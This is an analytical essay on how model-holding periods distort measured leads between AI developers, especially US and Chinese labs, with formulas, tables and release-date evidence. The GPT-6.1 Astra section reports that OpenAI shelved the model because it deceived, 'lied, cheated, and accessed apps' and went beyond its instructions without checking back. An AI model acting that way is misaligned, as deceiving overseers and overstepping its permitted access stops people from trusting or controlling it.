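Even if the leader holds longer when it is far ahead, a long measured lead can overstate the true one, depending on how much holds also vary for other reasons. Take k = ½ and true leads with a standard deviation of two months, as before. If the other variation in the hold difference has a standard deviation of half a month, a measured lead of ten months implies a true lead of about 12.4. If that standard deviation is two months, the implied true lead is about 7.6, because regression toward the mean outweighs the leader's extra holding. The two effects balance when it is one month. Choosing between these corrections requires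 internal dates from both companies at several thresholds, since release dates alone cannot separate k from the spread of the holds.

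## Do equal holds cancel when the gap is in score points or is changing?

So far, every lead has been the time between two developers reaching the same threshold. People also describe a lead as the difference between two scores on one date, and the same data can give both. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at 160 on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. The best closed models scored 171, a gap of 11 points. Closed models had scored 157 in March and 162 in April, so the gap in time was six to seven months.

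Equal holds don't distort the time between two releases at any single threshold, but they can distort the difference in scores and the estimate of how long the lead is today.

### Gaps in points

Suppose each developer's best internal score rises in a straight line, and call the number of points it gains per unit of time its slope. The leader's best public model is the one it had internally L months ago, and the follower's is the one it had F months ago. So

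- leader's public score = leader's internal score − (leader's slope × L)
- follower's public score = follower's internal score − (follower's slope × F)
- public gap = internal gap − (leader's slope × L) + (follower's slope × F)

The third line subtracts the second from the first. The public gap equals the internal gap only if slope times hold is the same for both developers, so equal holds are enough only when the slopes are equal too. Suppose the leader gains 18 ECI points a year, the follower gains 14, and both hold for three months. The public scores then omit 4.5 points of the leader's progress and 3.5 of the follower's, so the public gap is one point too small. For the errors to cancel, the follower would have to hold for about 3.9 months.

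If scores do not rise in straight lines, each product becomes the number of points the developer gained during its hold, which can be far from the average when progress comes in jumps. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. By Mantell and Stewart's figures, it scored 166, nine points above Gemini 3.8 Flash from early September. Even a two-week hold can hide nine points if it contains a jump like that.

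Unlike a gap in time, a gap in points also depends on how the scale spaces its scores. Stretching part of the scale changes the number of points between two models, but not which earlier model a later one matched. For example, the Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100, and scaling01 had to undo the resulting compression near the top before converting the index's scores to ECI.

### A measured lead is as old as the holds

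When both developers hold every model for the same h months, the public race is a replay of the internal race with a delay of h months. Any comparison between public models today, in points or in time, therefore gives the answer that a comparison between internal models would have given h months ago. In particular,

- today's measured lead = the true lead of h months ago

This does not require straight-line trends, and it is consistent with equal holds cancelling at a threshold. The measured lead is exactly right for the level the follower has just released. But the follower has since reached higher levels internally, and the lead at those levels may be larger or smaller.

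How much the delay matters depends on how fast the lead is changing. If the leader's slope is 18 and the follower's is 14, the follower gains in one month what the leader gained in 0.78 months (14/18). The lead therefore grows by 0.22 months each month, and three-month holds on both sides understate today's lead by three times that, or 0.67 months. In general, the lead grows each month by 1 − (follower's slope ÷ leader's slope). If the follower is improving faster, the lead is shrinking and equal holds overstate it.

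When the holds differ, the identity from the first section applies at the level of the follower's newest public model, which the follower reached internally F months ago:

- today's measured lead = (true lead of F months ago) − L + F

For straight lines, replacing the old lead with today's gives

- today's measured lead = today's true lead − L + F × (follower's slope ÷ leader's slope)

The last two terms cancel when the leader's slope times L equals the follower's slope times F, the same condition as for points. Estimating today's lead therefore requires these products to be equal, however the gap is expressed. Estimating the lead at the last threshold that both have reached with a released model requires only equal holds.

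### Looking backward and looking forward

These time gaps measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 distinguishes these backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones, which measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Both are leads at a threshold, which is the follower's current level for the backward-looking gap and the leader's for the forward-looking gap.

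If the leader's slope is 18, the follower's is 14 and the internal gap is nine points, the backward-looking lead is six months, because the leader gained its last nine points in half a year. The forward-looking lead is 7.7 months, because the follower needs that long to gain nine points. The same reasoning as before gives its measured version:

- today's measured forward-looking lead = (true forward-looking lead of L months ago) − L + F

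The table applies the formulas to this example.

| Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Public gap | Measured lead, backward | Measured lead, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.0 points | 6.0 months | 7.7 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8.0 points | 5.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 3 months | 3.9 months | 9.0 points | 6.0 months | 7.7 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 2.7 points | 1.8 months | 2.3 months |
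| 1 month | 5 months | 13.3 points | 8.9 months | 11.4 months |

The holds in the table are constant. When holds change, backward-looking and forward-looking leads depend on holds from different periods. A backward-looking lead depends on the leader's hold on an old model and the follower's hold on its newest. A forward-looking lead depends on the leader's hold on its newest model and the follower's hold on a model it has not built yet. Suppose the follower always holds for one month, and the leader has recently gone from one month to four. The measured backward-looking lead stays correct until the follower matches a model that the leader held for four months, but the measured forward-looking lead is already three months too short.

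scaling01's estimates from July 2026 show how much the starting date matters. Looking backward from Kimi K3, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 using fitted trend lines. Looking forward, the Chinese trend line would reach the estimated score of Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The count would be about 12.4 months from the day Anthropic's staff first had an early version, and about 8.9 from the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's first public model of similar ability. The end date depends on the follower's hold. scaling01 fitted the Chinese trend to release dates, so the forecast includes a typical past Chinese hold and would be too early if Chinese developers began holding their models for longer.

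### How fast the scores are rising

The slopes of 18 and 14 are close to scaling01's estimates for Anthropic and Moonshot. The table compares these with Epoch AI's estimates for the whole public frontier.

| Whose best public score | ECI points a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, before April 2024 | about 8 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier, from April 2024 | about 15 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier, non-reasoning models | 6 | Epoch AI |
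| Frontier, reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, without Mythos Preview | 18.1 | scaling01 |
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | 25 | scaling01 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 | scaling01 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 | scaling01 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 | scaling01 |

The frontier estimates of 14 and 15 agree well, although Epoch AI obtained them from different periods and different sets of models. The newer one is a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extended to 22 October, the line predicts a score of 167.2, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 173. The best models that week, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. By November the top two were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

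The estimates for single companies are less certain because each depends on a few models. scaling01 had only a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch AI's September data puts at 157.3. In the Epoch AI data, Moonshot gained 16.6 points a year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, while Anthropic gained 18.6 a year between Claude Opus 4 and Fable 5. With these slopes, three-month holds on both sides understate the gap by half a point and the lead by a third of a month. With scaling01's slopes of 25 for Anthropic and 13.8 for Moonshot, they understate the gap by 2.8 points and the lead by 1.3 months. For Z.ai chasing OpenAI, with slopes of 16.2 for Z.ai and 14.3 for OpenAI, they overstate the lead by 0.4 months.

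For holds of a few months, the delay usually matters less than a modest difference between the holds, since each extra month the leader holds its model takes a full month off the measured lead. In points, the delay's effect can also be smaller than ordinary revisions to the scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, a two-point lead, while Mantell and Stewart give 169 and 166, a three-point lead. On software engineering alone, Lee has Astra three points behind.

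Slopes also do not reliably convert published gaps in points into published gaps in time, or the reverse. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months. Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for when an open model has caught up. An analyst should therefore correct a gap in points with the formula for points and a gap in time with the formula for time, rather than convert between them.

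### When the leader speeds up

Slopes also change, and holds hide the most recent changes. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 was mostly due to OpenAI. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at different times. If so, a lead could open when one company gets the boost and stop growing when the other does.

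Anthropic's acceleration is clearer in its unreleased models than in its public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but in the published version Anthropic redacted most of the data that mattered most to the conclusions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

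Suppose the leader and the follower both hold models for three months before release. Two months ago, the leader's slope doubled from 18 to 36 points a year, while the follower's stayed at 14. No public model reflects the change yet. Over the last three months, the leader has gained 7.5 points internally and the follower 3.5, so the public gap is four points smaller than the internal gap. Before the change, it was one point smaller.

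The backward-looking lead takes much longer to respond, because it depends on how fast the leader was improving when it passed the follower's present level. If the follower was nine points behind when the leader sped up, the follower needs 7.7 months to reach the level the leader had then, and another three to release a model at that level. The backward-looking lead therefore begins to reflect the change after almost eleven months, compared with three for the gap in points and the forward-looking lead.

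## What happens with groups of labs and models that are never released?

Most published leads compare groups, such as American and Chinese developers, using the date of the first public release by any member of each group.

The identity M = T − L + F also applies to groups of labs if L and F are the groups' effective holds. A group's effective hold is the time from when any member first has a capability to when any member, possibly a different one, first releases it. Suppose one lab reaches a threshold on 1 January and releases on 1 July, while a second lab in the same group reaches it on 1 February and releases on 1 March. The labs held their models for six months and one month, but the group's effective hold is two months, from 1 January to 1 March.

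### The first release comes from a short hold

A group with more labs has more chances of a short hold, and only the earliest release counts. To see how large the effect can be, let n labs reach a capability at the same moment and let each hold it for an exponentially distributed time with mean m, independently of the others. The chance that one lab is still holding after t months is e^(−t/m). The chance that all n are still holding is that number multiplied by itself n times:

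- chance that nobody has released after t months = e^(−nt/m)

This is again an exponential distribution, with mean m/n. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same rule to how soon someone who is refused a restricted model gets an equivalent by theft, imitation or a foreign release, whichever comes first.

With a mean hold of four months for every lab, four labs have an expected effective hold of one month. So

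- four leading labs against one follower: average measured lead = average true lead − 1 + 4, which is three months too long
- one leading lab against four followers: average measured lead = average true lead − 4 + 1, which is three months too short

Every company in both cases has the same holding habits, so a check of the companies one by one would find nothing wrong. The error is still nearly as large as some published leads. It favours whichever side has more labs. (A larger group is also likelier to include a lab that gets there early, but that is a real advantage and belongs in the true lead.)

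Most of the drop in the expected wait comes from the first few labs. A second lab cuts the wait from four months to two, while a fourth cuts it only from 1.3 months to one. Comparing a group of four labs with a group of two therefore gives an error of one month in the estimated lead.

The effect also depends on how much holds vary. If every lab always held for exactly four months, the first release would come after four months no matter how many labs there were. The table gives the expected effective hold for labs that arrive at the same time, with the same mean hold throughout.

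| Each lab's hold (mean 4 months) | One lab | Two labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 or 6 months, equally likely | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Anything from 0 to 8 months, equally likely | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The exponential distribution probably exaggerates the error. It gives each lab a 22% chance of holding a model for less than a month, which is hard to reconcile with the testing that companies do before release. If every hold consisted of two months of unavoidable testing plus an exponential delay with a mean of two months, four labs would have an effective hold of 2.5 months. The error against a single follower would then be 1.5 months instead of 3.

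A delay that affects all the labs at once also weakens the effect, because no lab in the group escapes it. Commey's independence assumption rules out such common shocks, but American labs faced something like one in the summer of 2026. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June, and that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. When the government holds back two of the leading labs at once, fewer labs in the group could end the hold by releasing a model.

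### Labs that arrive at different times

Leading labs don't reach a capability on the same day. Suppose the second lab reaches it *a* months after the first, and the two holding periods are independent and exponentially distributed, as before.

On its own, the first lab would release after m months on average. The second lab matters only if the first is still holding when it arrives, and the chance of that is e^(−a/m). From that moment two labs are holding. An exponential hold has no memory of how long it has already lasted, so the expected remaining wait is m/2 where it would have been m. The second lab therefore saves m/2 months with probability e^(−a/m):

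- expected effective hold = m − (m/2) × e^(−a/m)

With m = 4 and a = 0, the effective hold is two months, as above. With a = 4, e^(−1) is 0.37 and the effective hold is 4 − 2 × 0.37 = 3.3 months. A rival four months behind shortens the wait by less than a month, because the first lab has usually released by then.

The same reasoning applies to a third and a fourth lab, each of which matters only if no other lab has released before it arrives. The table is based on equal intervals between arrivals and an average hold of four months before release. The last column shows the error when the four labs lead a single follower with the same average hold.

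| Months between arrivals | Effective hold, two labs | Effective hold, four labs | Four labs' lead overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

How long models stay at the top of the ECI gives a rough idea of realistic intervals. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Mantell and Stewart. These periods are measured between release dates, and a company's own next model can end its lead, so they do not directly measure how far apart rivals are. If rivals now arrive one to three months apart, the error in the example is between one and two months.

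The GPT-4 period also suggests that the effect has changed over time. When one lab is a year ahead of its rivals, the group's effective hold is that lab's own hold. Once several labs are close together, the group's effective hold shortens, so its measured lead over a follower grows even if no company has changed its policy and the true lead is the same.

For the United States and China, the net error is probably smaller than the last column implies, because China also has several strong developers. If each side has four labs, with the American ones a month apart and the Chinese ones two months apart, the effective holds are 2.1 and 2.6 months, and release dates overstate the American lead by about half a month. The error could be larger in a comparison of open and closed models. If only one or two companies publish the weights of models at a given level while four or five sell access to such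 models, release dates will make the closed side look further ahead than it is.

### Shelved, restricted and weakened models

The analysis so far assumes that each lab eventually releases the models it builds. But a lab can shelve a model, give it only to selected partners, or sell a weaker version. The effective hold still applies in these cases because a hold is defined for a level of capability, not a particular model. It ends when any member of the group publicly releases a model at or above that level.

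Suppose a lab's best public model scores 150 on some index. The lab builds a model that scores 160 and sells a version that scores 156. The hold ends for levels 151 to 156, but continues for each level from 157 to 160 until a later public model, from this lab or another in the group, reaches it. A model therefore has no single holding period, since its hold can last a few weeks at one threshold and half a year at another.

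Releasing a weaker version of a model has the same effect on a measured lead as delaying the release. Suppose the leader's best internal score rises by 18 points a year, and it releases every model immediately, but in a version that scores three points lower. Three points is two months of progress, so each score becomes public two months after the lab reached it, which gives the leader an effective hold of two months.

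Partner access doesn't end a hold either. Commey also treats it as a separate stage, in which selected defenders work with the model while everyone else waits for public release or finds a substitute. Commey adds that substitutes are specific to a task, since a model may be good enough to find software vulnerabilities but not to carry out an intrusion. A hold can likewise end for one task and continue for another.

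### When some holds never end

The rule that equal mean holds cancel requires the means to exist. If a lab holds nine models for three months each and never releases a tenth, its mean hold has no fixed value. If the tenth hold is counted up to the present, the mean is 3.9 months after one year and 6.3 after three, and it keeps growing. Averaging only the released models gives three months, but that figure describes only the models the lab chose to release. The median is more useful here, as an exception to the general preference for means, because it is three months whatever happens to the tenth model.

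In practice, a later model usually ends the hold. Suppose a lab finishes a model every c months, releases it after h months unless it shelves it, and shelves a fraction q of its models at random. If each model is better than the one before, a level first reached by a shelved model becomes public with the next model that the lab does release. Each shelved model adds c months to the wait, and the average number shelved in a row is q/(1 − q). So

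- average effective hold = h + c × q/(1 − q)

A lab that produces a new model every four months and holds each one it releases for three months has an effective hold of three months if it shelves nothing, 4.3 months if it shelves a quarter of its models, and seven months if it shelves half. If the leader shelves a quarter and the follower shelves none, the average measured lead is 1.3 months too short, even though both labs hold each released model for three months.

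One company's cancelled model also affects a comparison of countries much less than a comparison of two companies, because other labs in the same country may release models that reach the same level. If four labs each shelve a quarter of their models independently, the chance that all four shelve their own model that reaches a given level is about 0.4%.

Sometimes the leader keeps every model above some capability level private, so the follower's release is the first the public sees at that level. Because the leader has no release date there, the analyst must either drop that level or count the follower as ahead. If the leader later releases a model in response, the measured lead is negative. The release dates then reflect when the leader was willing to sell, and they contain almost no information about who developed the capability first.

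Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research ability for internal use. The two most common reasons were keeping an advantage over competitors (12 interviews) and a shortage of computing power (10). Unlike a course of safety tests, neither reason has a natural end date. But companies' need for revenue and investment also came up in 10 interviews, as a reason to release. The sample is small (the team invited 182 people), and the predictions are about models that can speed up AI research, so they are weak evidence of how labs will treat ordinary products.

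### Claude Mythos Preview

The case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview involves partner access, a weakened version and a model that was never released to the public. Anthropic says it restricted the model largely because of its hacking skills, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require the restriction. The table continues the model's history past the April announcement.

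| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Partners get Mythos Preview | 42 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 for all users | 108 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 127 |

Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, so 9 June ends the hold only if Fable 5 is at least as capable. For most purposes it is. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the partner-only Claude Mythos 5, which is "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 has classifiers that send requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.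 The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 four points above the next-best public model, Opus 4.8.

The hold on hacking ability continued after 9 June. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers catch these tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. The company withheld Mythos Preview largely because of this ability, and continued to withhold it after the public could use an equally capable model for nearly everything else. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 later relaxed the restrictions slightly by allowing some searching for vulnerabilities, but it is meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5.

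A rival lab's release may have ended the American group's holding period for part of this ability. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the alarm about Mythos pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a launched model that was level with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. On those benchmarks, an American lead over China should be measured from the launch of GPT-5.5, whatever Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The holding period continued on any benchmark where Mythos Preview was clearly ahead.

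On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. A hold ends when the public can first use a capability, so this one still ended on 9 June. But the public had the model for only three days before the suspension, so someone who wants to know what customers could buy might prefer 1 July. That would lengthen the effective hold from 105 days to 127.

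### Which date should an estimate use?

The right date depends on which lead the estimate is meant to measure. If a Chinese company first has a model equal to Mythos Preview on 9 November 2026 and publicly releases it on 9 January 2027, its hold is two months. The American hold on general capability is 3.5 months, from 24 February to 9 June.

| Interval measured | Length | What it records |
|---|---|---|
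| 24 February to 9 November | 8.5 months | True lead |
| 9 June to 9 January | 7.0 months | Measured lead |
| 24 February to 9 January | 10.5 months | True lead plus the follower's hold |
| 7 April to 9 January | 9.1 months | None of these |

The identity holds, since 7 + 3.5 − 2 = 8.5. A comparison of public models should start from 9 June if it uses a general index such as the ECI. Starting from 7 April adds 63 days to the American lead, because it counts a model the public could not use while dating the Chinese model from its public release.

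An estimate of the true lead should start from the internal date, but staff had only an early version on 24 February, and the published scores come from the final one. Anthropic had the final version by 7 April at the latest, so the internal date for those scores falls in the six weeks between. In the example, this puts the true lead between 7.1 and 8.5 months. This range assumes that the Chinese date is internal too, since using a release date would add the Chinese hold to the result.

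An estimate can also leave out restricted models. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months "when you don't count Mythos", by comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 from April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Another commenter objected that the best internal model is what counts in a race to self-improving AI. Leaving out Mythos Preview is correct for a comparison of public models made before 9 June, but wrong for an estimate of who is ahead in development.

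### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a simpler case with fewer known dates. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

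GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so its hold never ends if the model is considered on its own. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by November. If the successor is at least as capable, the effective hold ended then, and the cancellation delayed the capability by at most two months compared with an October release. The whole hold was longer than that delay because it began when OpenAI first had the model, which was 28 September at the latest. It therefore lasted at least a month, plus any time OpenAI had the model before that date.

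The condition matters because retraining a model to be more honest and obedient may also change what it can do. If GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than the cancelled model at some task, such as long unsupervised work, the hold on that level of ability continued past November.

In a comparison between countries, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra matters only at levels that no other American model had publicly reached. The best public American models scored 169 on the ECI in late October. If Astra would have scored 172, its cancellation lengthened the American holding period only at levels 170 to 172. A Chinese model released that autumn with a score of 160 would have had the same measured lag whether or not Astra was released.

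Shelving a model for safety can also make it unclear when the hold started. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships them. If staff could not safely use GPT-6.1 Astra either, OpenAI had the capability under the definition but got little research out of it. A true lead dated from that model would correctly measure OpenAI's lead in building such a system but overstate its lead in being able to use one.

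## How long do AI developers hold finished models?

OpenAI has not published the date on which it first had GPT-6.1 Astra, and few companies publish such dates. Outsiders have to estimate holding periods from partial information, such as the day outside testers first got a model or the length of a pause. These estimates don't all start at the same stage of development. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and a director at Z.ai says the Chinese company releases models within hours, but the seven months are counted from an earlier stage than the hours.

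### When a hold starts and ends

Staff often begin using a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, while the company is still teaching it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Suppose a company ends pretraining on 1 January, gives staff an early version on 1 March and completes the final version on 1 April. It announces the model on 15 April, sells access from 1 May and publishes the weights on 1 June.

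| Start of the hold | Until announcement | Until paid access | Until weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 3.5 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| First internal use | 1.5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
| Final version | 0.5 months | 1 month | 2 months |

The hold for this model is two weeks to five months, depending on the dates chosen. Strictly, a hold starts when the company first has a version that reaches the threshold. That usually happens after pretraining, because later training adds much of the ability, but it can happen well before the final version. Outsiders can rarely identify the day, so the start of wide internal use is probably the best substitute.

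An analyst can count holds from any stage of development, as long as it is the same stage for both companies. The calculation then gives the lead at that stage. Counting from the end of pretraining instead of from the final version adds the length of the later training to each hold, and the additions cancel if both companies spend the same time on it. Using different starting points creates a false difference between the holds. Suppose both companies need two months of further training after pretraining and release the final version a month later. An analyst who counts the leader's hold from the end of pretraining and the follower's from the final version gets three months and one month. Adding the two-month difference to a measured lead of four months gives six months, when the true lead is four.

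When a hold ends depends on which models the estimate compares. Commey lists the release dates of five models whose weights are now public. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, so its hold should end on 16 July in a comparison of all public models and on 27 July in a comparison of open-weight models. OpenAI took 264 days from announcing GPT-2 to publishing its largest version, while Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day of announcement. A forum user argues in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that the natural boundary is where a model leaves the company, which would end the hold for Mythos Preview when partners received it.

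A training pause also changes the measured hold by different amounts depending on the starting point. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A two-week pause adds two weeks to a hold counted from the end of pretraining and nothing to one counted from the final version. Counting from the final version is right for abilities that the model gains only after the pause, because the company gets them two weeks later. The pause shortens the company's true lead, and release dates correctly reflect the loss.

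### American developers

GPT-4 is the best-documented early case. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites OpenAI's system card as evidence that the model was available inside the company for six months before its release in March 2023. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts about seven months from the end of pretraining to release. The two figures are consistent, because staff would have started using the model some time after pretraining ended. Neither figure measures how long OpenAI held the released version, which had further training and may have been better at many tasks than the model OpenAI had in the summer of 2022.

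The evidence for o1 is much weaker. Buck says OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, from November 2023, when reports of a project called Q* first appeared, to the release in September 2024. But those reports do not show that the project had already produced a model as good as o1. METR received o1-preview nine days before the public did. The published dates therefore show only that the hold lasted between nine days and ten months.

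For later models, the dates of outside testing give a rough minimum for the holding period. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these dates from system cards and testers' reports, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand. The table covers the models with exact dates for both the start of testing and the release.

| Model | Testers had a version by | Public release | Days between |
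|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |

The median is about 12 days. The true holds are probably longer, because a company has a version before it sends one to outside testers, and it may send it late. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". The true holds could also be shorter. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), models can change significantly in the 20 business days before release, so the testers' version may have been less capable than the released one. This error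 can be large, as with GPT-4o. Outside testers had versions from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch, but OpenAI described these as snapshots from different stages of training.

Other published statements confirm internal use but give no dates. In the May 2026 version of the same commentary, Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying staff used several snapshots of Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Anthropic also used versions of Opus 4.7 substantially before releasing it. Some Nvidia employees tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

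According to press reports on 24 March 2026, GPT-5.5, known inside OpenAI as Spud, had recently finished pretraining. If the reports were right, the time from the end of pretraining to release fell from about seven months for GPT-4 to little more than one month for GPT-5.5. Some observers doubted that OpenAI could fit the remaining training and testing into a month, so the reports may have been late or imprecise.

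Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests longer holds for the most capable models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety rules. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it had a model with unusual hacking ability for at least four weeks. Some training was still under way in mid-August, so the hold on the final version may have been shorter. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model for security reasons, according to CyberScoop. That delay was added to the usual hold, so the total must have been longer than six weeks.

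First internal use doesn't always lead steadily to release, either. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few staff a model trained for long-running tasks. They found kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, a holding period counted from that trial includes time when OpenAI had the capability but got little use from it.

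### Chinese developers

The most direct evidence about how long Chinese developers hold finished models comes from one interview, given in late 2025 by Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product and generative AI strategy, on the ChinaTalk podcast. The transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*. When the researcher Nathan Lambert asked how long the company takes to release a model once training is done, Li answered "several hours" and said the team runs some evaluations and then publishes the weights. Z.ai does not send the model to public leaderboards first, and business partners may get only two or three hours' notice.

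There are reasons to believe Li. The answer was partly a complaint, since Li would have liked a week to prepare partners and instead had to negotiate with them at short notice. Z.ai also has little to gain by waiting. Li said that many American firms will not use a Chinese company's own service, so Z.ai gets noticed mainly by publishing weights.

But the hours run from the end of all training, so this is the shortest of the possible counts. Li also said that Z.ai built GLM-4.5 by first training three separate models, for reasoning, coding and acting as an agent, and then training a single model to imitate all three. The reasoning model may therefore have had GLM-4.5's reasoning ability weeks before the final model existed. For a threshold on a reasoning test, the hold would start with that earlier model. The interview doesn't include dates for it.

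One company's usual practice in 2025 is also weak evidence for other companies and later years. Li said that Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team also publish weights, which gives them some of the same reasons to hurry, but that large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have more computing power and spread it over several teams. Such a company may have less need to release each model immediately. In 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, so its own practice may have changed too. Commey's release dates for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 don't help here because they don't show when training ended.

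### Have holds become shorter or longer?

Buck argues that competition has shortened holding periods and that companies now release models fairly quickly after training and evaluation. Buck also says OpenAI's lead has shrunk since ChatGPT, so it probably can no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. The testing dates from 2025 and early 2026 are consistent with this, but they don't prove it because they give only minimum holding periods.

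In the same post, Buck estimates how far into the future an outsider would have to see to learn as much as a new employee of an AI company learns from private information. Buck's median guess was 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff Buck consulted. This is not an estimate of L or F, because it covers everything useful for making AI go well, including how companies train models to be safe and how their managers behave. Buck thinks employees learn about new models' abilities only slightly earlier than outsiders do, so most of the 2.5 months must come from other kinds of knowledge.

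On internet forums, people often guess that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. That matches GPT-4 but little of the later evidence that includes dates. The guess may still be right for particular abilities. For example, a company can have an experimental model that is far ahead at mathematics and no product that matches it.

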